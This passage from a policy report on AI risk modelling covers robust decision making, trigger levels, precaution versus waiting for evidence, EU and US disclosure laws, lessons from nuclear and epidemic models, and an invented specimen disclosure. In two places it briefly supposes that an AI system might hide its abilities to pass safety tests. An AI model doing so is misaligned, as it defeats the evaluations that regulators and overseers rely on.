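RAND chose the 200 futures to cover a wide range of conditions, so the plan's failure in 25 of them does not mean it has a 12.5% chance of failing. Adding another hundred dry futures would make any plan that is vulnerable to drought look worse. Robust decision making therefore only partly avoids the problem of weighting scenarios. The conditions that cause a failure are more informative than the number of failures, because readers can judge how plausible those conditions are.

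The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, relied on such conditions when it planned new rules for the river's two main reservoirs. According to its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), scientists disagreed about how likely different river flows were, so the agency tested each option in 1,200 futures. Under one option, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year (about 14.7 cubic kilometres) for ten years. The worst decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so anyone who expects a repeat of it can see that the option is risky.

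The options differed considerably in very dry periods. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026) gives a median Lake Powell level of 3,475 feet with no new action and 3,565 feet under an option called Enhanced Coordination. The dam cannot generate electricity below 3,490 feet.

Robust decision making can show when a plan will fail, but it cannot determine who should get less water, and the analysis did not bring the seven states that share the river to an agreement. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reported that some experts and water managers thought the options did not cut water use enough in some scenarios, and that the estimated flows did not allow for future scarcity. As there was no consensus, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) proposed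 a ten-year framework that the government could adjust to the river's condition. In August 2026, a few weeks after both reservoirs hit record lows, the Interior Department (2026) adopted rules for the first two years.

### Robust decision making for AI policy

There are few applications to AI so far. One is another RAND study, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), which looks for policies that would increase growth without greatly increasing inequality. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and proposes treating policies as hypotheses to test and revise.

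Sytsma distinguishes automation that replaces human workers from automation that improves work machines already do. The study tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds in thousands of simulated futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how strongly tasks depend on one another. The study measured income growth, inequality, regret and how often each package met its goals.

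Every top-performing package included strong incentives for improving existing automation, whatever the goal. Whether to also encourage replacing workers depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. Sytsma suggests that governments consider moderately restraining such replacement, particularly if they want to keep growth at its historical level while limiting inequality.

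All the futures came from one economic model, so the results are robust to different parameter values but not to a mistake in the model's structure. Sytsma also did not study catastrophes. Researchers could do a similar study of ransomware by varying the experts' estimates, the links between the steps of an attack and the speed of software repairs, then look for the conditions in which each safeguard fails.

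For example, suppose identity checks prevent 30% of the damage done through a developer's online service but none of the damage done with downloadable models. Suppose also that software repairs cost the same and prevent 10% of all damage. The checks prevent more only if criminals using the service cause more than a third of all damage. Investigators could estimate that share from past attacks, even if experts still disagreed about total losses.

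### Signposts and triggers

The water agency's check every five years made its plan an adaptive policy, meaning one that includes instructions for changing it. RAND describes such strategies as combining measures to take now, signposts to monitor and measures to hold in reserve. A signpost is a measurable quantity, such as the gap between water supply and demand, and a trigger is the value at which a reserve measure takes effect.

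A trigger has to allow for the time it takes to respond. If the harm grows exponentially, then:

trigger = highest tolerable level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a country can tolerate €800 million a year of AI-enabled fraud, and its regulator needs 18 months to notice a rise and bring in restrictions. If the fraud doubles every six months, it will grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger for responding should be €100 million. If it doubles every three months, the trigger has to be €12.5 million, which might be too small to detect among ordinary fraud. Even at that faster rate, cutting the response time to six months would raise the trigger to €200 million. Preparing the restrictions in advance may therefore help more than measuring fraud more precisely.

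Report 9 uses intensive care admissions as its signpost, but they give a late warning because they rise weeks after infections do. Tests of AI systems could give earlier warning than crime counts, unless the tests are saturated or a system hides its abilities.

An adaptive policy also needs a reserve measure that still works when the trigger is reached. A developer can restrict an online service within hours but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Offering a powerful model only as an online service at first, and allowing downloads later, would leave time to respond. This fits the advice in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that policymakers should be able to act early, scale up their response and adjust it as conditions change.

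### Precaution and its own risks

People who favour early restrictions often appeal to the precautionary principle. A well-known version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The underlying argument is that restricting unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than acting too late, because a government can lift a restriction but cannot undo an irreversible disaster.

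Britain's response to BSE shows how a government can choose a policy while the probabilities are disputed. In 1989 it banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food, although nobody had shown that the disease could infect people. Slaughterhouses did not always follow the ban, and many people had already eaten infected meat. But at a modest cost, the ban kept some of the most infectious tissue out of food for more than six years before the government announced a possible link to vCJD.

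The main reply is that precautions can also do harm. In 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an American army base, and killed one. Fearing a pandemic, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people. The virus never spread widely, but the vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, or roughly one per 100,000 people vaccinated. Some experts had wanted to stockpile the vaccine and use it only if the virus spread, which would have been an adaptive policy with a trigger. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza might spread too fast for that.

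Restricting AI could likewise delay medical research or deprive security teams of tools for finding software flaws. It could also move development to countries with weaker safeguards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance because it would forbid the restrictions too.

A worst-case argument for a restriction has to include the worst case under that restriction. The table of three policies assumed that a ban always costs €100 billion. Suppose there is a fourth possibility, in which criminals attack the country with foreign AI systems and a ban would stop its defenders from using AI. If the losses in that case are €500 billion with a ban, €400 billion with no regulation and €200 billion with testing, maximin selects testing instead of a ban.

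Sunstein's objection does not refute the weaker version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty alone does not justify inaction. But that version applies only to cost-effective measures, so a regulator still needs either rough probabilities or a break-even calculation.

### Waiting for evidence

The same disagreement appears in the debate on "evidence-based AI policy". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and other researchers, argues that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. People who share this view worry that a law based on speculation will target the wrong danger, burden useful research and be hard to repeal.

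In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but argue that governments neglect some risks when they demand too much of it before regulating. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI developers also control much of the information about their own systems, so a high standard of proof could reward a company for not investigating the risks of its systems.

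Scientists may not agree soon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change. By the time researchers have studied one generation of AI systems, companies may have released another.

People died years after eating BSE-infected meat, which supports the worry that evidence will arrive too late. The swine flu vaccinations support the worry about acting too early. Both cases also show that how much evidence to require should depend on the measure. If a disaster would cost 100 units, a reporting rule that costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of preventing it is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster is above 1%. A ban that costs 30 and would certainly prevent it is worthwhile only when that probability is above 30%. A single standard of proof for both would either block the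 reporting rule or make the ban too easy to justify.

Both sides support measures that produce evidence, such as more research and greater transparency from developers. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study risks. These measures are cheap compared with a ban, but reports of dangerous incidents will not prevent harm if nobody has the power to act on them.

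Someone who opposes a restriction for lack of evidence should say what evidence would be enough and whether it could arrive in time. For ransomware it probably could, because attacks are frequent and a rise would show up before losses became catastrophic. Timely evidence is less likely for loss of control, because an AI system that hides its abilities could pass its tests until the harm begins.

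## Standards for AI risk models used by regulators

A regulator that has decided how much evidence to require must still judge whether a developer's risk model is good enough to count as evidence. Laws in Europe, California and New York require large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, but none specifies how to build a risk model or how accurate it has to be. Epidemiologists, civil servants, climate scientists and nuclear engineers have standards for their own models, some written after embarrassing failures, and AI regulators could borrow from these standards.

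### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

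Measure 3.3 of the code, on risk modelling, requires signatories to start from written scenarios and use methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines that phrase only as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". The definition names no methods, so a developer cannot tell whether a Bayesian network is necessary or a list of scenarios is enough. Measure 3.4 also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate, so a developer can follow the code without calculating a probability.

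Other parts of the code are more demanding. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty that takes into account, for example, how accurate similar assessments have been. They also have to send the European AI Office a report, and the public gets at most a summary. The report explains their assumptions about how people will use the model and lists the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing it would fail. They have to update the report if one of those conditions occurs or a serious incident casts doubt on the case. For their most capable models, they also have to update it at least every six months in most cases. Each update needs a date, a version number and a log of what changed and why.

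Signatories also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, they have discussed combining these estimates into an industry-wide forecast.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, but it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how recent safety incidents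 changed their risk assessments, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The AI Office could clarify "state of the art" without a new law, because it may issue guidance on the code's concepts, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk, and a report before releasing each new model. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of AI. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

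New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that date. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires developers to describe in detail how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

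Neither American law requires a numerical estimate or sets a probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers a "foreseeable and material risk" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). One developer might set the threshold for a material risk at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 20, so both could publish honest frameworks and make opposite decisions about the same system.

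Outsiders also struggle to check what developers report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, European campaigners and researchers warn that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

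### Standards in other fields

In 2021 Simon Pollett and colleagues published EPIFORGE 2020, a 19-item checklist for papers on epidemic forecasting. Researchers who follow it state whether they made the forecast before anyone knew the outcome, document their assumptions, and share their data and code or explain why they cannot. They also compare the forecast with a simpler benchmark where possible and explain its uncertainty in non-technical language. Most of these items would suit AI risk models. A ransomware model, for example, should have to predict losses better than a line that continues the recent trend. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item even if its model is bad.

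The UK Treasury's Aqua Book, first published in 2015, sets out who is responsible for analysis inside government. In 2012 the Department for Transport had to cancel its award of a major rail franchise, partly because of errors in calculating how much money bidders had to guarantee. The Treasury then reviewed the models that departments relied on, and that review led to the book. It separates the roles of the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and the assurer who checks it. The amount of checking should match what is at stake. The book had been official guidance for five years when Vallance showed the out-of-date curve of 4,000 deaths a day at a press conference, so guidance alone does not ensure that someone checks the slides.

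The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses probability words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Its authors rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how good and how consistent the evidence is. This partly answers Knight's worry that a guess of 5% looks the same as a measured 5%, because readers can see that the guess is rated low confidence.

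Giving probability terms fixed meanings works only if readers know those meanings. David Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. Definitions also differ between organisations. SPI-M-O used "highly likely" to mean 80% to 90%, which the IPCC would call only "likely".

### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bands

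The Reactor Safety Study is the closest precedent for a regulator relying on a model of catastrophes that have not happened. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed it in 1975 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year. The study's executive summary compared the risk of mass deaths from a hundred nuclear plants to the risk from meteorites.

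In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bands were in general "greatly understated". Data on many kinds of failure were scarce, and the reviewers criticised some of the statistics. They also thought the team had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards. One occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems.

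Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make it much more likely that a system and its backup both fail. If each of two backup pumps fails 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other, both fail about 1 time in 900.

Lewis's group still supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more, particularly to decide which safety problems to work on. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American commercial reactors had by then run for very roughly 500 reactor-years, so the study's central estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of a core melt by that date. The accident is some evidence that the estimate was too low,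 although one accident cannot refute it.

The accident began with a minor fault and became serious through a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Like Report 9, it was more reliable for setting priorities than for estimating total harm.

### Stating the assumptions

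AI regulators could apply these lessons to a risk model's assumptions, ranges and updating. A developer could keep a public register of the model's assumptions, with the evidence for each one, the modellers' confidence in it and what would show that it no longer holds. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking assumptions in this way because attackers, defences and AI systems can all change after the modellers have finished. The register should also mark each assumption as either a condition of the projection or the modellers' own estimate. Such a register would have made the Omicron projections much easier to judge afterwards.

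A register of assumptions takes staff time to maintain, and a long one may go unread. A useful register would therefore start with the assumptions that most affect the model's results, like the three parameters that most affected CovidSim's.

Every headline number should also be labelled as a forecast, a projection or a reasonable worst case. This takes little effort, but people mistook the swine flu figure of 65,000 deaths for a prediction even though it was labelled a worst case. The label should therefore include the probability of a worse outcome. A more serious objection is that a developer could call everything a scenario so that no outcome could prove it wrong. Regulators could prevent this by requiring some forecasts that anyone can check within a year.

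Developers should also state which steps or factors they treat as independent. The Reactor Safety Study shows how much can go wrong with such assumptions. Estimating every connection between factors would take a lot of work. An easier test is to run the model twice, once with all the factors independent and once with all of them rising and falling together. If both runs lead to the same decision, nobody needs to estimate the connections, and if they don't, the regulator knows to investigate them. The test is therefore useful even if, as developers may object, the second run is unrealistic and gives a frighteningly wide range.

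### Reporting the range

Next to each range, a developer should list what the range leaves out, and roughly how much each omission raises or lowers the estimate. The vCJD projections of 2003 left out infection through blood, and a reader could not have learned that from the range. The list takes little work to write, but no list is complete, and lawyers may fill it with standard warnings. Asking for the direction and size of each effect makes such warnings harder to use. A regulator can dispute "omits stolen copies of the system, which could double the damage" more easily than "results may differ".

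Regulators should require at least two models for important decisions, because one team's choice of structure can decide the answer, as when Flaxman and colleagues allowed R to change only on the dates of government measures. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues broadly agreed that AI regulators should expect to use several models, and saw this as a strength. Requiring a second model is the most expensive of these standards, because it could cost as much as the first. Two models that share a mistake can also give false reassurance, so the second team should be independent of the first and change the most important assumption, such as how quickly defenders respond.

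Sensitivity tests show which inputs drive the result. They are cheap for a model that multiplies a handful of factors, because it runs almost instantly. Jackson and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose that AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, so that damage rises from €10 million to €60 million. The share of the increase due to each depends on which change the analyst makes first:

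| Order | Due to more attackers | Due to greater success |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers first | €10 million | €40 million |
| Success first | €30 million | €20 million |
| Average (the Shapley value) | €20 million | €30 million |

If the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least internally consistent. It may still be inaccurate, and no sensitivity test can reveal a route to harm that the model omits.

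Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing parts of a model against experiments. If experts estimate that an AI system raises a novice's success at one step from 10% to 30%, researchers can run a randomised trial of that step. A result of 12% would count against the estimate long before any catastrophe. Trials cost more than calculations and cover only the steps that researchers can safely reproduce, and volunteers may behave differently from criminals. But unlike checks of internal consistency, a trial can show that part of a model is wrong.

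### Updating and scoring

Putting a date and version number on every estimate would take almost no effort and would let anyone notice that a chart shown on 31 October relies on a scenario from 9 October. Regulators need the old versions to see whether the estimates have been improving, though developers may worry that critics or lawyers will use those versions against them.

It is harder to decide when a developer has to revise an estimate. Most of the workshop's participants preferred revisions triggered by events, such as the release of a much more capable system, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. Scheduled revisions can come too late when AI is changing quickly and be wasteful when it is not. The EU code uses both schedules and events, but developers decide for themselves whether an event has "materially undermined" their case for release, so they could avoid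 revising for as long as they could argue that nothing important had changed. Regulators could agree on measurable triggers in advance, such as any AI system solving 90% of the benchmark behind the estimate. Frequent triggers would be expensive if each one meant questioning the experts again, and participants worried that there are already too few people and too little money for this work.

The reasons for a revision matter as much as its size, but readers of IHME's May 2020 update could not tell how much each reason had contributed. The EU code's change log requires an explanation, but an explanation can leave out these contributions. Developers could measure them by making one change at a time and reporting the result after each, which takes little work if they have kept the old version. The amounts depend on the order of the changes, as in the table of Shapley values, so developers should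 fix the order beforehand or average over the possible orders.

Finally, developers should forecast things that people can observe soon, such as the number of ransomware attacks next quarter or the result of a planned trial. An outside body could hold the forecasts and score them, for example with the interval score. Twenty forecasts would be enough to catch serious overconfidence. If a modeller's 90% ranges are well calibrated and the outcomes are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer of the 20 ranges will contain the outcome.

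The main difficulties are waiting for results and collecting reliable data. Jackson and colleagues note that sources vary widely in how they estimate damage, so the scorer has to choose one source before the results arrive. A developer might also pick easy questions, which is a reason for the regulator to pick the questions instead. Good scores on ordinary crime would be weak evidence that a team's estimates of rare disasters are reliable, but bad scores would be a strong reason to distrust them.

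### Who should build the model

Developers know their systems best because they have the test results, the usage logs and often the only access to a version without safeguards. But they also lose money if the risk estimate is high. If a model multiplies four factors to estimate risk, a developer that lowers each by 15% cuts the estimate by almost half, and each number may still look reasonable.

A regulator has no product to sell and can compare several companies, but it may have too few skilled staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter also worried that nobody at the office was assigned to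 monitor new developments in AI. A regulator that builds its own risk model may become reluctant to admit mistakes in it, and ministers can pressure the regulator's staff.

An independent body could avoid some of these conflicts, but it would depend on developers for access and possibly for income. Jackson and colleagues warn that no organisation should help a developer with its risk model and later audit it. Assigning auditors at random from an approved pool would weaken commercial ties, because developers could not choose a lenient auditor.

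Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic models and outside evaluators to check, challenge and extend them using the evaluators' own information. This division makes sense because it puts most of the cost on the companies that create the risk. It works only if evaluators can rerun the model with different inputs and publish their disagreements. A regulator's own staff could then examine only the assumptions on which the developer and the evaluator differ.

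Participants also discussed creating a body like the IPCC to compare models from many teams and report on them to governments. Jackson and colleagues point out that the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar motives. A small panel of specialists could work faster, but companies might not trust it with their data. Publishing each team's estimate beside the joint one would reduce the pressure to agree, because readers could see how far the joint estimate was from the highest and lowest.

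### Gaming, false precision and dangerous detail

Any rule that attaches consequences to a number gives developers a reason to influence that number. If they may choose the method after seeing the results, they can try several reasonable methods and submit the lowest risk estimate. The regulator could ask them to register the method, the inputs they will measure and the risk threshold before testing begins. Jackson and colleagues note that thresholds fixed in advance probably need simpler models that other people can reproduce. It is also easier to find weaknesses in a simple, predictable method, so the regulator should keep some test tasks secret.

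Requiring numbers can also produce false precision. Some participants doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, because the detail could make a result look more accurate than it was. An estimate of €413 million suggests much better knowledge than "between €100 million and €2 billion". With a limit of €1 billion, a developer whose central estimate is €990 million would pass and one at €1.01 billion would fail, although the difference is too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty. Limiting the probability of exceeding €1 billion is better, because a developer with a wide range then has a reason to get better evidence. But this makes the estimate of the upper tail more important, and Lewis's review found that nuclear engineers had been overconfident about that kind of uncertainty.

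Publishing a model in full could help attackers by showing which step of an attack is hardest and how AI makes it easier. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the scenarios and parameters. They add that a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. For example, a public diagram could show that the estimate depends on how fast firms patch their software, but not name the software.

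Secrecy can also hide weak arguments. New York lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026). This is a reasonable minimum, but someone outside the company should also confirm that each removal is justified. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing the confidential versions through a secure platform that American financial regulators already use.

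Developers may prefer not to look for a danger if finding it exposes them to lawsuits. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report a risk in good faith before they have a solution. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and others report safety problems to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. This protection should cover the report but not the decision to release a system despite the risk. Otherwise a developer could avoid responsibility for a danger by disclosing it.

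### A specimen disclosure

The following disclosure is for an invented AI system called Larch 2. It estimates added damage with this formula:

added damage = criminal groups using the system × attempts per group × rise in the chance of success × damage per success

The regulator in this example requires action if added damage has more than a 5% chance of exceeding €1 billion in a year. The ranges assume that each input follows a lognormal distribution.

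| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, dated 1 December 2026; replaces 2.0 |
| Question | How much will Larch 2 add to ransomware damage at small firms in 2027? |
| Type of statement | Projection, on condition that Larch 2 remains available only as an online service |
| Central estimate | €100 million: 100 groups × 50 attempts × 5 percentage points × €400,000 |
| Doubt about each input | 90% range from half to double the value shown |
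| Result if the inputs are independent | 90% range €25 million to €400 million; 0.3% chance of more than €1 billion |
| Result if the inputs rise and fall together | 90% range €6 million to €1.6 billion; 9% chance of more than €1 billion |
| Second model, by an outside evaluator | Firms repair software faster as attacks increase: 90% range €10 million to €360 million; 0.5% chance of more than €1 billion |
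| Confidence | Low: one trial with novices, and nine experts who disagreed about the number of groups |
| Left out | Attacks on hospitals and large firms (estimate too low); criminals who would otherwise use a rival system (estimate too high) |
| Changes since version 2.0 | Up from €80 million: new trial results added €30 million, and removing duplicate incident reports took off €10 million |
| Next revision | By 1 June 2027, or within 30 days if someone steals the system, any AI system solves 90% of the benchmark, or reported attacks exceed 1,600 in a quarter |
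| Forecast for scoring | 900 to 1,600 reported attacks on small firms in the first quarter of 2027 (90% range) |
| Withheld from the public | Steps of the attack and the chance of success at each; the regulator and the evaluator have them |
| Responsibility | The developer built the main model; the regulator picked the evaluator at random and paid it from a levy on all developers |

The central estimate is only a tenth of €1 billion, so reporting it alone would suggest that Larch 2 was comfortably within the limit. Two of the three results are within the limit, but the one with linked inputs is over it. In the IPCC's terms, a 9% chance and a 0.3% chance are both "very unlikely", so using only those words would hide the difference that determines whether Larch 2 meets the limit.

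The regulator can also consider partial dependence between these inputs. The chance of exceeding €1 billion rises above 5% once the correlation between the logarithms of each pair of inputs is greater than about 0.6. Investigators could use records of past attacks to check whether the groups that attack most often also succeed most often and cause the most damage per victim. If those correlations were well below 0.6, the developer would have a much better case for release, as long as the omitted attacks on hospitals and large firms did not add too much risk.
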